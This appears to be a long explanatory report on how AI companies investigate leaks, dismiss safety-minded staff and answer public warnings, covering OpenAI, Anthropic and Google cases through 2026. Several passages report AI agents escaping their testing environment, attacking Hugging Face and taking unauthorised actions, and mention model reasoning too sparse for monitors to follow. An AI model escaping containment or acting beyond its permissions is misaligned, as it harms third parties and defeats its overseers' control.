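OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher over outside contacts before. In April 2024, after an internal investigation, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman the previous autumn. His dismissal therefore raised suspicions about company politics as well as safety.

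Aschenbrenner later gave his side in a podcast interview, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. He said he had sent the board a memo about OpenAI's security and then received a formal warning from HR. OpenAI later dismissed him, and he says it cited his raising those concerns with the board as a reason. It also alleged that the brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers contained sensitive information, which he denies. He said OpenAI had also questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company".

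In both cases OpenAI objected to contact with outside researchers, and the employees said they had shared nothing sensitive. Safety researchers often send drafts to colleagues elsewhere, partly because few people understand the subject. A company can restrict this, but it needs to tell staff what they must remove from a draft and who has to approve it.

The cases differ in what the employees learned about the accusations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi's critical commentary on the 2026 dismissals, notes that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for. It suggests that OpenAI may have said less in 2026 because Aschenbrenner's account had embarrassed the company. There is no direct evidence for this, and, as the commentary acknowledges, employers also have ordinary legal reasons to say little about a dismissal.

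Aschenbrenner could argue about a particular document, but Korbak and Balesni can only deny leaking in general, because OpenAI has not identified a message or file for them to explain.

### How to run a fair leak inquiry

At-will employment generally lets a company dismiss someone without taking any of the steps below. They are still worth taking, because a company that accuses the wrong person leaves the real leaker in place. A careful record will also help the company if the employee later claims that the dismissal was retaliation. Readers can judge OpenAI's conduct only in part, because the public record comes mostly from the researchers and the company may have done more than it has disclosed.

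#### Define the scope

The company should write down what it thinks happened before it interviews anyone. In this case it had at least four possible allegations to separate:

- someone gave confidential information to The Information;
- someone gave confidential information to Greenblatt or another outside researcher;
- someone used an unapproved app for company business;
- someone misused access to an executive's email.

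Proving one allegation does not prove another. An employee may have used Signal every day without ever disclosing a secret. Investigators can expand an inquiry when they find something new, but they should record the new allegation and give the employee a chance to respond to it.

OpenAI started with the first allegation, and at some point its investigators focused on Greenblatt. By the end, Korbak and Balesni faced complaints about how they had communicated with outsiders, and Wang faced a complaint about email. OpenAI has not said whether its inquiry identified the source of the article. It questioned people besides these three, which is some evidence that it had not settled on them from the start.

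#### Preserve the evidence

Investigators should secure company records first, including Slack messages, email and logs of who opened which documents. They should also tell the people involved not to delete anything and to turn off disappearing messages. An announcement like OpenAI's may warn the leaker, so the company should copy its records before making one.

Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI gave such an instruction. An employee who keeps disappearing messages on after receiving it has probably destroyed evidence on purpose. Without the instruction, the setting is much weaker evidence of intent, because people also use it to protect themselves if a phone is lost or stolen. Korbak calls it a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley.

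Suppose, for example, that 20 people knew the leaked detail and one of them leaked it, so each starts with a 5 percent chance of being the leaker. Suppose also that 90 percent of leakers would use disappearing messages. If 60 percent of innocent colleagues use them too, finding them on someone's phone raises the chance that this person is the leaker to only about 7 percent. If just 10 percent of innocent colleagues use them, the chance rises to about 32 percent. Investigators who want to treat disappearing messages as evidence should therefore find out how many other staff use them.

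Even if nobody had leaked anything, OpenAI had a good reason to dislike disappearing messages, because messages about the Hugging Face investigation could become evidence. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. A company that expects such a lawsuit can reasonably require staff to keep business messages on systems it controls, but it should tell them the rule before it punishes anyone for breaking it.

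Preservation should also cover evidence that helps the employees. If their accounts are true, OpenAI's own systems probably hold Wang's first request to IT, her report to the executive, and the permission for Balesni to talk to Greenblatt. The investigators need to look for such records because employees lose access to them the day they lose their jobs.

#### Limit access to personal devices

A company can usually search the laptops and accounts it provides, but a personal phone may also contain medical information, family photographs and messages to a lawyer.

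Section 980 of the California Labor Code generally forbids employers to require or ask employees to disclose passwords for their personal social media, open it in the employer's presence or reveal its contents. The law's definition of social media includes instant and text messages, so it probably covers Signal. An employer may still ask an employee to reveal material that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, if it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. It may not punish an employee for refusing a demand that violates the section. A company should have a lawyer check the current text before it asks to see anyone's phone.

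If California law applied, OpenAI's strongest argument would be that it asked only for particular chats with a suspected leaker. A request to unlock the whole phone is harder to fit within the exception, especially if officers looked at anything else. The public accounts do not show what the officers opened, whether the researchers could refuse, or what OpenAI told them would happen if they did. An employee who unlocks a phone in a room with company security officers may not feel free to refuse.

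Searching a phone creates a risk for the company too. If an investigator looking for chats with Greenblatt finds a message to the state attorney general, the company now knows about a report that may be legally protected. If it dismisses the employee the next week, it can no longer claim that it did not know about the report. It is safer for the employee to export only the relevant conversation, or for an outside lawyer to review the phone and pass on only relevant messages.

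#### Choose an independent decision-maker

The person who decides on a dismissal should not have a stake in the dispute behind it. People inside OpenAI had disagreed about how much METR should be allowed to see. The company says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep third parties away from its intellectual property. Korbak says he warned that METR would get too little access. Both are reasonable concerns, but anyone who had argued strongly for either would have been a poor choice to judge Korbak's dealings with METR. The executive whose inbox Wang opened should likewise have had no part in deciding her case.

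OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Korbak says its head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, but the head of safety may not have made the decision. OpenAI could have asked board members to review the evidence before the dismissals, excluding any member with whom Balesni had discussed his proposal. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies because they wanted these bodies to hear some facts "from us directly". It is unclear whether any of the three had reviewed the case earlier.

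#### Let the employee answer

Before it decides, the company should tell the employee what it believes they did, in enough detail for them to respond. Investigators can specify the file or message in question without identifying a witness. If revealing the evidence would expose a secret, they can show it to the employee without letting them keep a copy.

The September interviews gave the researchers some chance to respond, because the investigators told Balesni whom they suspected and asked about his chats. But the three say nobody raised a rumoured allegation about a "board-level memo" with them, and they believe the allegation rests on a mistaken assumption. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said to METR or when. These accounts suggest that the company questioned the employees but did not present its conclusions to them before it acted. OpenAI could rebut this by saying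 when it presented those conclusions, without revealing what they were.

This step can correct mistakes. If investigators saw only that Wang had opened an executive's email, they might suspect her of spying. Her requests to IT, if they exist, would make an accident a much more likely explanation.

#### Put the findings in writing

For each allegation, the company should record what it found, the evidence, the text of the rule and the reason for the penalty. It should finish the record before the dismissal, because a reason written after a public dispute begins will look like an excuse. The employee should receive at least a summary.

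The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI calls its inquiry thorough, and it may well have an internal report. Its wish to keep employment matters private is a good reason not to publish one, but it does not explain why the company could not give the three researchers the findings about them. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns and predicted it would not. The Associated Press observed that the statement of 9 October was no more specific about the reasons.

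### Written rules for staff who work with auditors

Most employees can follow a confidentiality agreement by not discussing their work outside the company, but an employee assigned to an outside investigation has to share internal information. Korbak had to tell METR enough about the Hugging Face attack for the investigation to succeed, without revealing technical secrets. He could lose his job if he revealed them.

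Greenblatt's changing roles made it harder to see what employees were allowed to discuss with him. He had written a proposal about model design, was a senior employee of Redwood and worked as a contractor for METR, which has since hired him. An employee with permission to discuss the proposal with him would not necessarily be allowed to show him the attack logs, and permission to share the logs would not cover the design of Astra. If permission to "talk to Greenblatt" was only spoken, an employee and a security officer could have different ideas of what the company had allowed.

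The hardest questions arise when explaining a safety problem would reveal a secret. Suppose an auditor asks why the company did not notice an attack sooner, and the true answer is that the model writes down too little of its reasoning for anyone to follow. An employee cannot explain this fully without describing how the model works. The company could instruct employees in writing to say that the model's reasoning is hard to monitor, decline to explain the design, and refer the question to a named manager. The auditor would then know that the explanation was incomplete and could say so in the report.

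Written rules for this work should cover:

- the people who may receive information, and in which role;
- the kinds of information that staff may share freely, only with approval, or never;
- the approved apps, and how long staff must keep messages;
- the person who can approve an exception quickly, and where that person records it;
- what to do after a mistake, and a promise that the company will treat prompt reporting in the employee's favour.

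A company can set out at least part of this, as Anthropic did in October 2026. When it announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, it said its own employees should share information with them, except in certain categories. One of these was model architectures, because of the high risk of a leak. That rule would stop an employee from answering the auditor's question in full, but the employee would know about it beforehand.

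In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". OpenAI said that it agreed with their recommendations and that many of its own researchers already work productively with such organisations. Those OpenAI researchers may have clear instructions that outsiders have not seen. But Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

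That fear could weaken an audit even if OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals were sound. Auditors depend on employees to tell them which logs matter and where to look for problems. An employee who does not know which disclosure led to a colleague's dismissal may answer only the exact question asked.

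## What companies say in public

Companies answer public safety warnings in five main ways: they decline to comment, deny that a departure was related to safety, dispute the technical claim, agree with the concern, or adopt what the employees asked for. Anthropic used two of these within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reported that the company did not immediately reply, and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted a spokesperson who agreed that AI would bring "unprecedented risks".

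| Type of statement | Example | What it left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to comment | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered reporters who asked about Coxon | Everything, including whether managers had already heard the concern |
| Denying a link to safety | OpenAI said the departure of Ryan Beiermeister, a policy executive, was unrelated to any issue she had raised | Whether the issue was a real problem |
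| Disputing the technical claim | Google said in 2022 that the evidence did not support engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that its chatbot was sentient | How outsiders could check that evidence |
| Agreeing with the concern | Anthropic said it had "always been transparent" about the risks of AI | Whether it was acting responsibly, which Coxon denied |
| Adopting the demand | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter | What either company would do differently |

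Silence on the first day is weak evidence of anything, since the company may have had only an hour to respond before the reporter's deadline. A denial about motive can be true even if the employee was right about the danger. Companies also combine these answers. In October 2026, OpenAI agreed with the recommendations of three researchers it had just dismissed and denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns.

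### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprinted most of his thread. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and said both were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and builds its own successors. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He believed people at Anthropic had, but that they expected nobody else to act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press and admitted in private that they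 were afraid.

Coxon was hopeful that US companies could agree to slow down together, but he thought that preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models. He urged researchers at AI companies, including his former colleagues, to consider calling for different conditions.

The researcher who quit Anthropic accused neither company of a specific violation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call their safety work fake. In a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, he said he had found Anthropic's efforts earnest. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

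A warning this general would have had little legal protection, because it identified no violation and went straight to the public. But Anthropic also had few legal grounds to object, because the thread contained no technical secrets. Its closest thing to inside information was the remark about what executives say in private.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees' equity starts to vest after six. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest in one of the two companies he criticised. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity.

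The thread passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg thinks public anger over data centres had made the audience receptive, and he warns that a large audience does not make a claim more credible. But the attention does make it harder for the company to stay silent. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the independent senator Bernie Sanders had both commented.

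### The colleagues who agreed with him

Three current Anthropic employees supported Coxon under their own names. The most senior was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

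In a second post, Hubinger said that the risk from current models was low, as Anthropic's latest Risk Report had concluded. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors, and said this was happening faster than the company had expected.

Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, said he was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that concern tends to rise with seniority. He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win. He wrote that current methods can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot align them robustly. The plan, if there was one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their own successors. A third safety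 researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

These posts are good evidence of what some well-placed people at Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence that they are right. People outside Anthropic share the fear, though. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

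Hubinger also did not endorse the whole thread. Coxon had written that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, whereas Hubinger defended its efforts and conceded that they might not be enough. In their coverage, Gold and colleagues reported Hubinger's estimate as under 10 percent, the opposite of what he had written.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not immediately comment to the Wall Street Journal. Gold and colleagues reported that when CNN asked, the company replied by pointing to Hubinger's second post, which called the present risk low. It did not answer his first post, which admitted that there was no plan.

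The spokesperson quoted by City AM said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", tested its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and had a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The spokesperson added that the company wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable" way to pace the release of powerful models.

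Much of this missed Coxon's point. He was worried about systems that companies have not built yet, which tests of current models can only partly address. The appeal to the scaling policy is also open to question. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who objects that the policy's third version drops unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. The spokesperson's statement does not make clear whether the policy could still make Anthropic stop if its rivals carried on.

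Coxon gave up his unvested equity by leaving when he did. The coverage that week mentions no discipline against Hubinger, Marks or Benton, and Anthropic would have found it awkward to punish Hubinger for one post while directing reporters to his next. Outsiders could not easily see a subtler penalty, such as a lost promotion or less access to sensitive projects. All three expressed opinions that their chief executive, Dario Amodei, had voiced in milder form for years, so their case is little evidence of how Anthropic would treat someone who published a failed safety test.

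### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of several AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the list of signatories from that day, which had 1,134 entries, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. News reports give different numbers because the total kept growing. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324.

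The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have disliked publicity, and others may have doubted that their bosses' signatures would protect them.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the insiders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The tools would presumably include ways for companies and governments to verify that a rival had stopped a large training run.

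The signatories asked for the means to slow AI down in case it became necessary, and people who disagreed about whether to slow down now could all sign. Some headlines suggested a broader request, and 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reported that the signatories wanted the government to slow AI down.

### What an endorsement costs

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement by the next day. The endorsement required very little of them in the short run, because the request was addressed to the government and did not oblige any company to stop a training run or set a date for doing so. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the statement appeared, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This was consistent with its endorsement.

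The two companies paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to growing concern within the industry, so pressure from staff may have had some effect. But the companies were also responding to break-ins and might have paused without any letter.

Anthropic's later wording shows how a company can support a slowdown without starting one. The company wanted a method of slowing down that was lawful, verifiable by outsiders, and adopted by the whole industry. Each condition is reasonable. An agreement between competitors to hold back products might break antitrust law, for example, and a company that slowed down alone could lose its lead to a less careful one. But until all the conditions are met, every company can continue at the same pace and say it is waiting for the others. Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", as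 had Amodei, had resigned over that reasoning.

Endorsement still helps employees somewhat, because a company that has publicly supported a way to slow AI development will struggle to portray an employee who argues for one as disloyal. Endorsement also gives critics a standard for judging the company's other conduct. Calvin's list of Anthropic's actions includes $500 billion of deals for computing power and a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state AI law. Amodei answered with his own list, which included support for California's SB 53 and a decision to delay the Mythos model. Zvi, often a harsh critic, accepted that the company had sacrificed a great deal by making these choices.

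An outsider can learn more from actions like these than from the endorsement of pacing. OpenAI's 2024 promise to release former staff from non-disparagement clauses was also easier to judge than the endorsement, because each former employee could check whether they had received a release. To make its support for pacing equally testable, a company would have to say what result would make it slow down, what work it would then stop, and which outsider would check.

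The protests continued after the endorsements. In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

### What limits a company's statement

Companies often have legal reasons to say less than the public wants. These reasons cover some subjects much better than others.

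#### Employee privacy

A company that publishes medical details, immigration status or colleagues' complaints from a personnel file may violate the employee's privacy. In California, the state constitution's right to privacy applies to private employers as well as to government. Privacy is a good reason not to say why someone left, but it does not explain silence about the danger they described, because a company can say whether a model passed a test without mentioning any employee.

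#### Defamation

A false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation can be defamatory, so a company that wrongly calls a researcher a leaker may have to pay damages. Proving that the statement is true is a defence. Leaving out the researcher's name does not always help, since colleagues and reporters may work out who is meant.

Vague wording doesn't fully protect a company from defamation claims. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to give opinions a blanket exemption from defamation law, because an opinion can imply false facts. "We lost confidence in her" is fairly safe, but adding "after what we found on her phone" invites readers to imagine something specific, which the company may have to prove.

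#### Securities disclosure

A company preparing to sell shares to the public must avoid statements that amount to an early sales pitch. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, it used an SEC rule for limited notices and gave no price or number of shares. It was still preparing its offering when Coxon resigned, so its lawyers had reason to review anything a spokesperson said about the company's prospects. The rules did not prevent the company from discussing a safety concern.

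The prospectus, known as an S-1, must disclose the main risks to investors, who can sue if it is misleading, so companies can be franker in it than in press statements. Zvi's *AI #193* quotes an amended version in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This is much more specific than "unprecedented risks" and closer to Coxon's warning two months earlier.

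A company that reassures the public can break the law, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it answers an employee's general warning by claiming that its safeguards are adequate, and its own tests show otherwise, the claim is a violation that employees can report. A colleague who reports it to the state attorney general may be protected, even though the employee who gave the original warning was not.

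#### Use in court

Lawyers for a dismissed employee will compare the company's public statements with its internal records and what it tells the judge. If the company gave different reasons for the dismissal, the employee can argue that the first was a pretext.

Employees' posts can also become evidence, because under the federal rules of evidence a current employee's statement about a matter within their job can generally be used against the employer. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan concerned his own field, so an investor suing Anthropic might well quote it. A disclaimer like Marks's makes clear that he is not speaking for the company, but it may not keep the post out of court. Coxon's later interviews would be harder to use in this way because he had already left.

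A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to forbid such posts. But a ban would discourage staff from raising concerns, and it could violate federal labour law if it stopped them from discussing their working conditions together.

### The harm in a vague accusation

In October 2026, OpenAI said that three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information" and committed a "significant breach of trust." These statements are hard for anyone to assess. People who work on advanced AI need access to valuable secrets, so other employers may decide not to risk hiring the researchers, who have no specific charge to rebut. People who already distrust OpenAI can easily conclude that it is hiding a worse reason.

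In a hypothetical case, a company dismisses an employee for sending two draft papers to an outside researcher without approval. The company has found no sign that the drafts went any further. It could describe the dismissal in several ways.

| Public statement | What another employer may conclude | What staff and reporters may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not comment on individual employees." | Very little | The company may be hiding retaliation |
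| "The employee committed a serious breach of trust." | The employee may have sold secrets | The company may have no better reason |
| "The employee sent two drafts outside without approval. We have no evidence that anyone else received them." | The employee broke an approval rule | Dismissal may have been too harsh, and they can ask how the company treated others who did the same |

The second statement harms the employee the most and gives the public almost no information. The third is fairer, but the company needs solid evidence for it and should consider the employee's privacy before using it.

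If privacy is the obstacle, the company can offer to publish its reasons with the employee's consent. An employee who refuses has less reason to complain about secrecy. The company can no longer claim that it is staying silent for the employee's sake if it won't make the offer. If it cannot support a specific accusation, it is better off using the first statement and answering the safety concern separately.

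## Dismissal and how to test the stated reason

When a company dismisses an employee who has raised a safety concern, it usually gives a different reason. That reason can be true and still be a pretext, if the company would have overlooked the same conduct in someone who had raised no concern. Five disputes at Google and OpenAI between 2020 and 2026 show how much outsiders can establish about whether a stated reason is a pretext. In most of them, the employee had complained mainly inside the company, and there is no known ruling on any of the stated reasons.

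### Timnit Gebru: resignation or dismissal

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of AI. She and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained the draft, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Google was already using one such model, BERT, in its search engine.

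In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) reconstructs the two weeks that followed. In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, gave Gebru about a week to retract the paper or remove her own and her team's names from it. Gebru's manager had a document listing the paper's faults, but Kacholia told him to read it aloud rather than send it. Gebru replied with six pages in which she asked how she could revise the paper.

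On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had made sure her team was stable. She sent the other to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab. In it she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them.

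The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes Kacholia's reason for not waiting, which was that parts of the email to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Google has always maintained that Gebru resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the message in which Jeff Dean, the head of research, told staff he respected her "decision to resign". Dean also wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that it omitted newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to AIWI, a protest petition disputed this, alleging that the paper had passed the normal internal review five weeks before Google's leaders stepped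 in. About 7,000 people signed, some 2,700 of them Google employees.

Gebru had said she would leave, on a date still to be agreed, if Google did not meet her conditions. Google chose the date itself and cited her conduct as the reason, which looks more like a dismissal than an accepted resignation. But her ultimatum allowed the company to argue that she had resigned. An employee who wants to stay can avoid giving an employer that argument by demanding changes without offering to leave.

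Columbia Journalism Review reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai promised to look into her departure. Simonite reports that Dean later announced that the review had ended and said he was sorry Google had not "handled this situation with more sensitivity". His apology did not settle whether she had resigned.

### Margaret Mitchell and the copied files

Margaret Mitchell co-led the team with Gebru. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, after Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021. It told Fortune (2021) that its systems had locked her out automatically after an account "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several external accounts.

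Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. In a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company cited several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell wrote on Twitter that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal. She had publicly criticised Google in January over its treatment of Black women.

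Both accounts could be true, because a script that copies whole email threads will collect colleagues' messages and business plans along with the notes its author wanted. Whether this was a serious breach or a clumsy attempt to save evidence depends on what the files contained and who owned the external accounts, and neither is public.

Google described both women as managers. If they counted as supervisors, federal labour law did not protect them, even for emailing colleagues about how the company treated women.

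### Google's changes to research review

Part of the dispute with Gebru was about whether she had followed Google's rules for publishing research, which the company had only recently changed. VOA Learning English's *Google Sought Greater Control over Research Writings* describes a review process that Google created in 2020 for "sensitive topics", which covered dozens of subjects, such as China and bias in Google's own services.

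On the day Google dismissed Mitchell, its research executives held a staff meeting. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) carries Reuters's account, which is based on a recording. Dean told staff that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked a senior research director to clarify it. Teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and Google planned to introduce it everywhere by the end of June. Most papers would need no extra vetting.

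A clear questionnaire makes it easier to tell whether a researcher broke a rule. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would also need more input from lawyers and product teams. A product team has an interest in how a paper that criticizes its product is written.

Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had already complained to hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had made his co-authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks" in a paper, and delete references to Google's technology. Google replied that the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately and that its lawyers were not trying to control the tone. Legal inaccuracy could explain an edit to a word like "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it hardly explains the change to "concerns".

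### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, came to believe that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, had become sentient. On 6 June 2022, he wrote that Google had put him on paid leave "in connection to an investigation of AI ethics concerns" he had been raising inside the company, and that it might soon dismiss him. That month he also published transcripts of his conversations with the chatbot. Google dismissed him on 22 July. Kantrowitz (2022) first reported the dismissal in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*.

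According to CNN (2022), Google said it dismissed Lemoine for violating its employment and data security policies. The company said he had "persistently" broken clear rules on protecting product information, even after long discussions. A post on TechPowerUp says Lemoine, who thought of LaMDA as a person, argued that he had only shared a conversation he had had with a co-worker.

According to *Google Fires Engineer Who Warned That Company's AI Reached Sentience*, Google also called the claim of sentience "wholly unfounded", said it had worked for many months to clarify the matter with the engineer, and noted that LaMDA had gone through 11 separate reviews. The report does not explain how many of those reviews considered sentience. Google also did not identify in its statements which disclosure led to the leave and which to the dismissal.

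### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president whose team wrote the rules on how people may use its products. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination* reprints the Wall Street Journal's report on the dismissal. OpenAI was planning a mode that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Beiermeister had told colleagues that the mode could harm users, that OpenAI could not keep teenagers out of it well enough, and that the company's measures against child exploitation material were too weak.

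OpenAI dismissed her after she took a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", while OpenAI denied that the dismissal was linked to her warnings.

Several other employees opposed adult mode, as did members of the council that advises OpenAI on well-being. The report mentions no action against any of them. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not dismiss people for opposition alone, although a vice-president in charge of usage policy had more power than most to obstruct a launch.

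The alleged act has no obvious connection with her warnings, so outsiders cannot judge the stated reason by examining what she disclosed. They would need the complaint, the witnesses' accounts and her response, which OpenAI has good reason not to publish because they also concern the colleague. OpenAI may also have been sincerely mistaken about what she did, in which case the dismissal was unjust but the stated reason was not a pretext.

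### The Nimbus protests

In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud and AI technology to the Israeli government. They believed the Israeli military was using the technology in the Gaza war, which Google denied. Claims Journal reports that about 50 employees then filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, saying Google had unfairly dismissed them or put them on leave.

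Google accused the protesters of disrupting work. In their complaint, the workers called the protest "peaceful, non-disruptive" and directly connected to their working conditions. They also alleged that Google had punished some people for "perceived participation", which suggests that those people deny taking part. HR Dive reports that police arrested nine employees, that Google later dismissed them, and that the workers wanted their jobs back with back pay.

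Disruption gives a company a reason for dismissal that does not depend on the protesters' message. If an employer would dismiss people for occupying an office in support of a football club, it can also dismiss them for occupying it over a military contract. Federal labour law makes a similar distinction. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court held that a company could dismiss employees who had seized two of its buildings, even though the company had broken labour law. A sit-in of a few hours is much milder, so it matters whether the protesters blocked anyone, whether they left when asked, and how long they stayed.

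The company also has to establish these facts for each person. If it dismisses both an employee who refused to leave an office and one who stopped to watch for ten minutes, the decision is hard to explain except by the opinion they share. The 2018 Google walkout over sexual harassment also interrupted work, but the employees left their own desks and did not occupy anyone else's.

The Nimbus complaint has no known outcome. An earlier labour-board case, over Google's dismissal of activists in 2019, ended without a ruling. Google settled with one of the workers in 2021. Dave and Love report that the others later settled privately too, on undisclosed terms, and that the judge then dismissed the case. The lawyer for those workers said they were exhausted. A labour-board case may not reveal why a company dismissed someone, because both sides may prefer to settle.

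### Five questions about the stated reason

A reader can test a company's stated reason for a dismissal with five factual questions. Courts also apply their own rules about who has to prove what.

1. **When did the company act?** A dismissal soon after a disclosure is suspicious, but an employee who raises a concern every month will always be dismissed within a month of one. The date on which the company first looked into the misconduct is more informative. If an inquiry began before the disclosure, the timing favours the company.

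2. **Did the rule exist, and did the employee know it?** A written policy that staff had acknowledged is good evidence for the company. A rule that managers themselves found confusing is poor evidence.

3. **What happened to others who broke it?** Suppose 12 employees sent internal documents to personal accounts over three years. The company warned 11 and dismissed one, who was taking them to a competitor. If it then dismisses a critic who only wanted to work at home, the rule probably does not explain the difference. The comparison has to be with people who did the same thing, not with people who held the same opinion.

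4. **Did the company write the reason down, and did it stay the same?** The reason should name an act, which the "breach of trust" that the Associated Press reported at OpenAI in October 2026 does not. New details are normal as an inquiry goes on, but a new reason needs an explanation.

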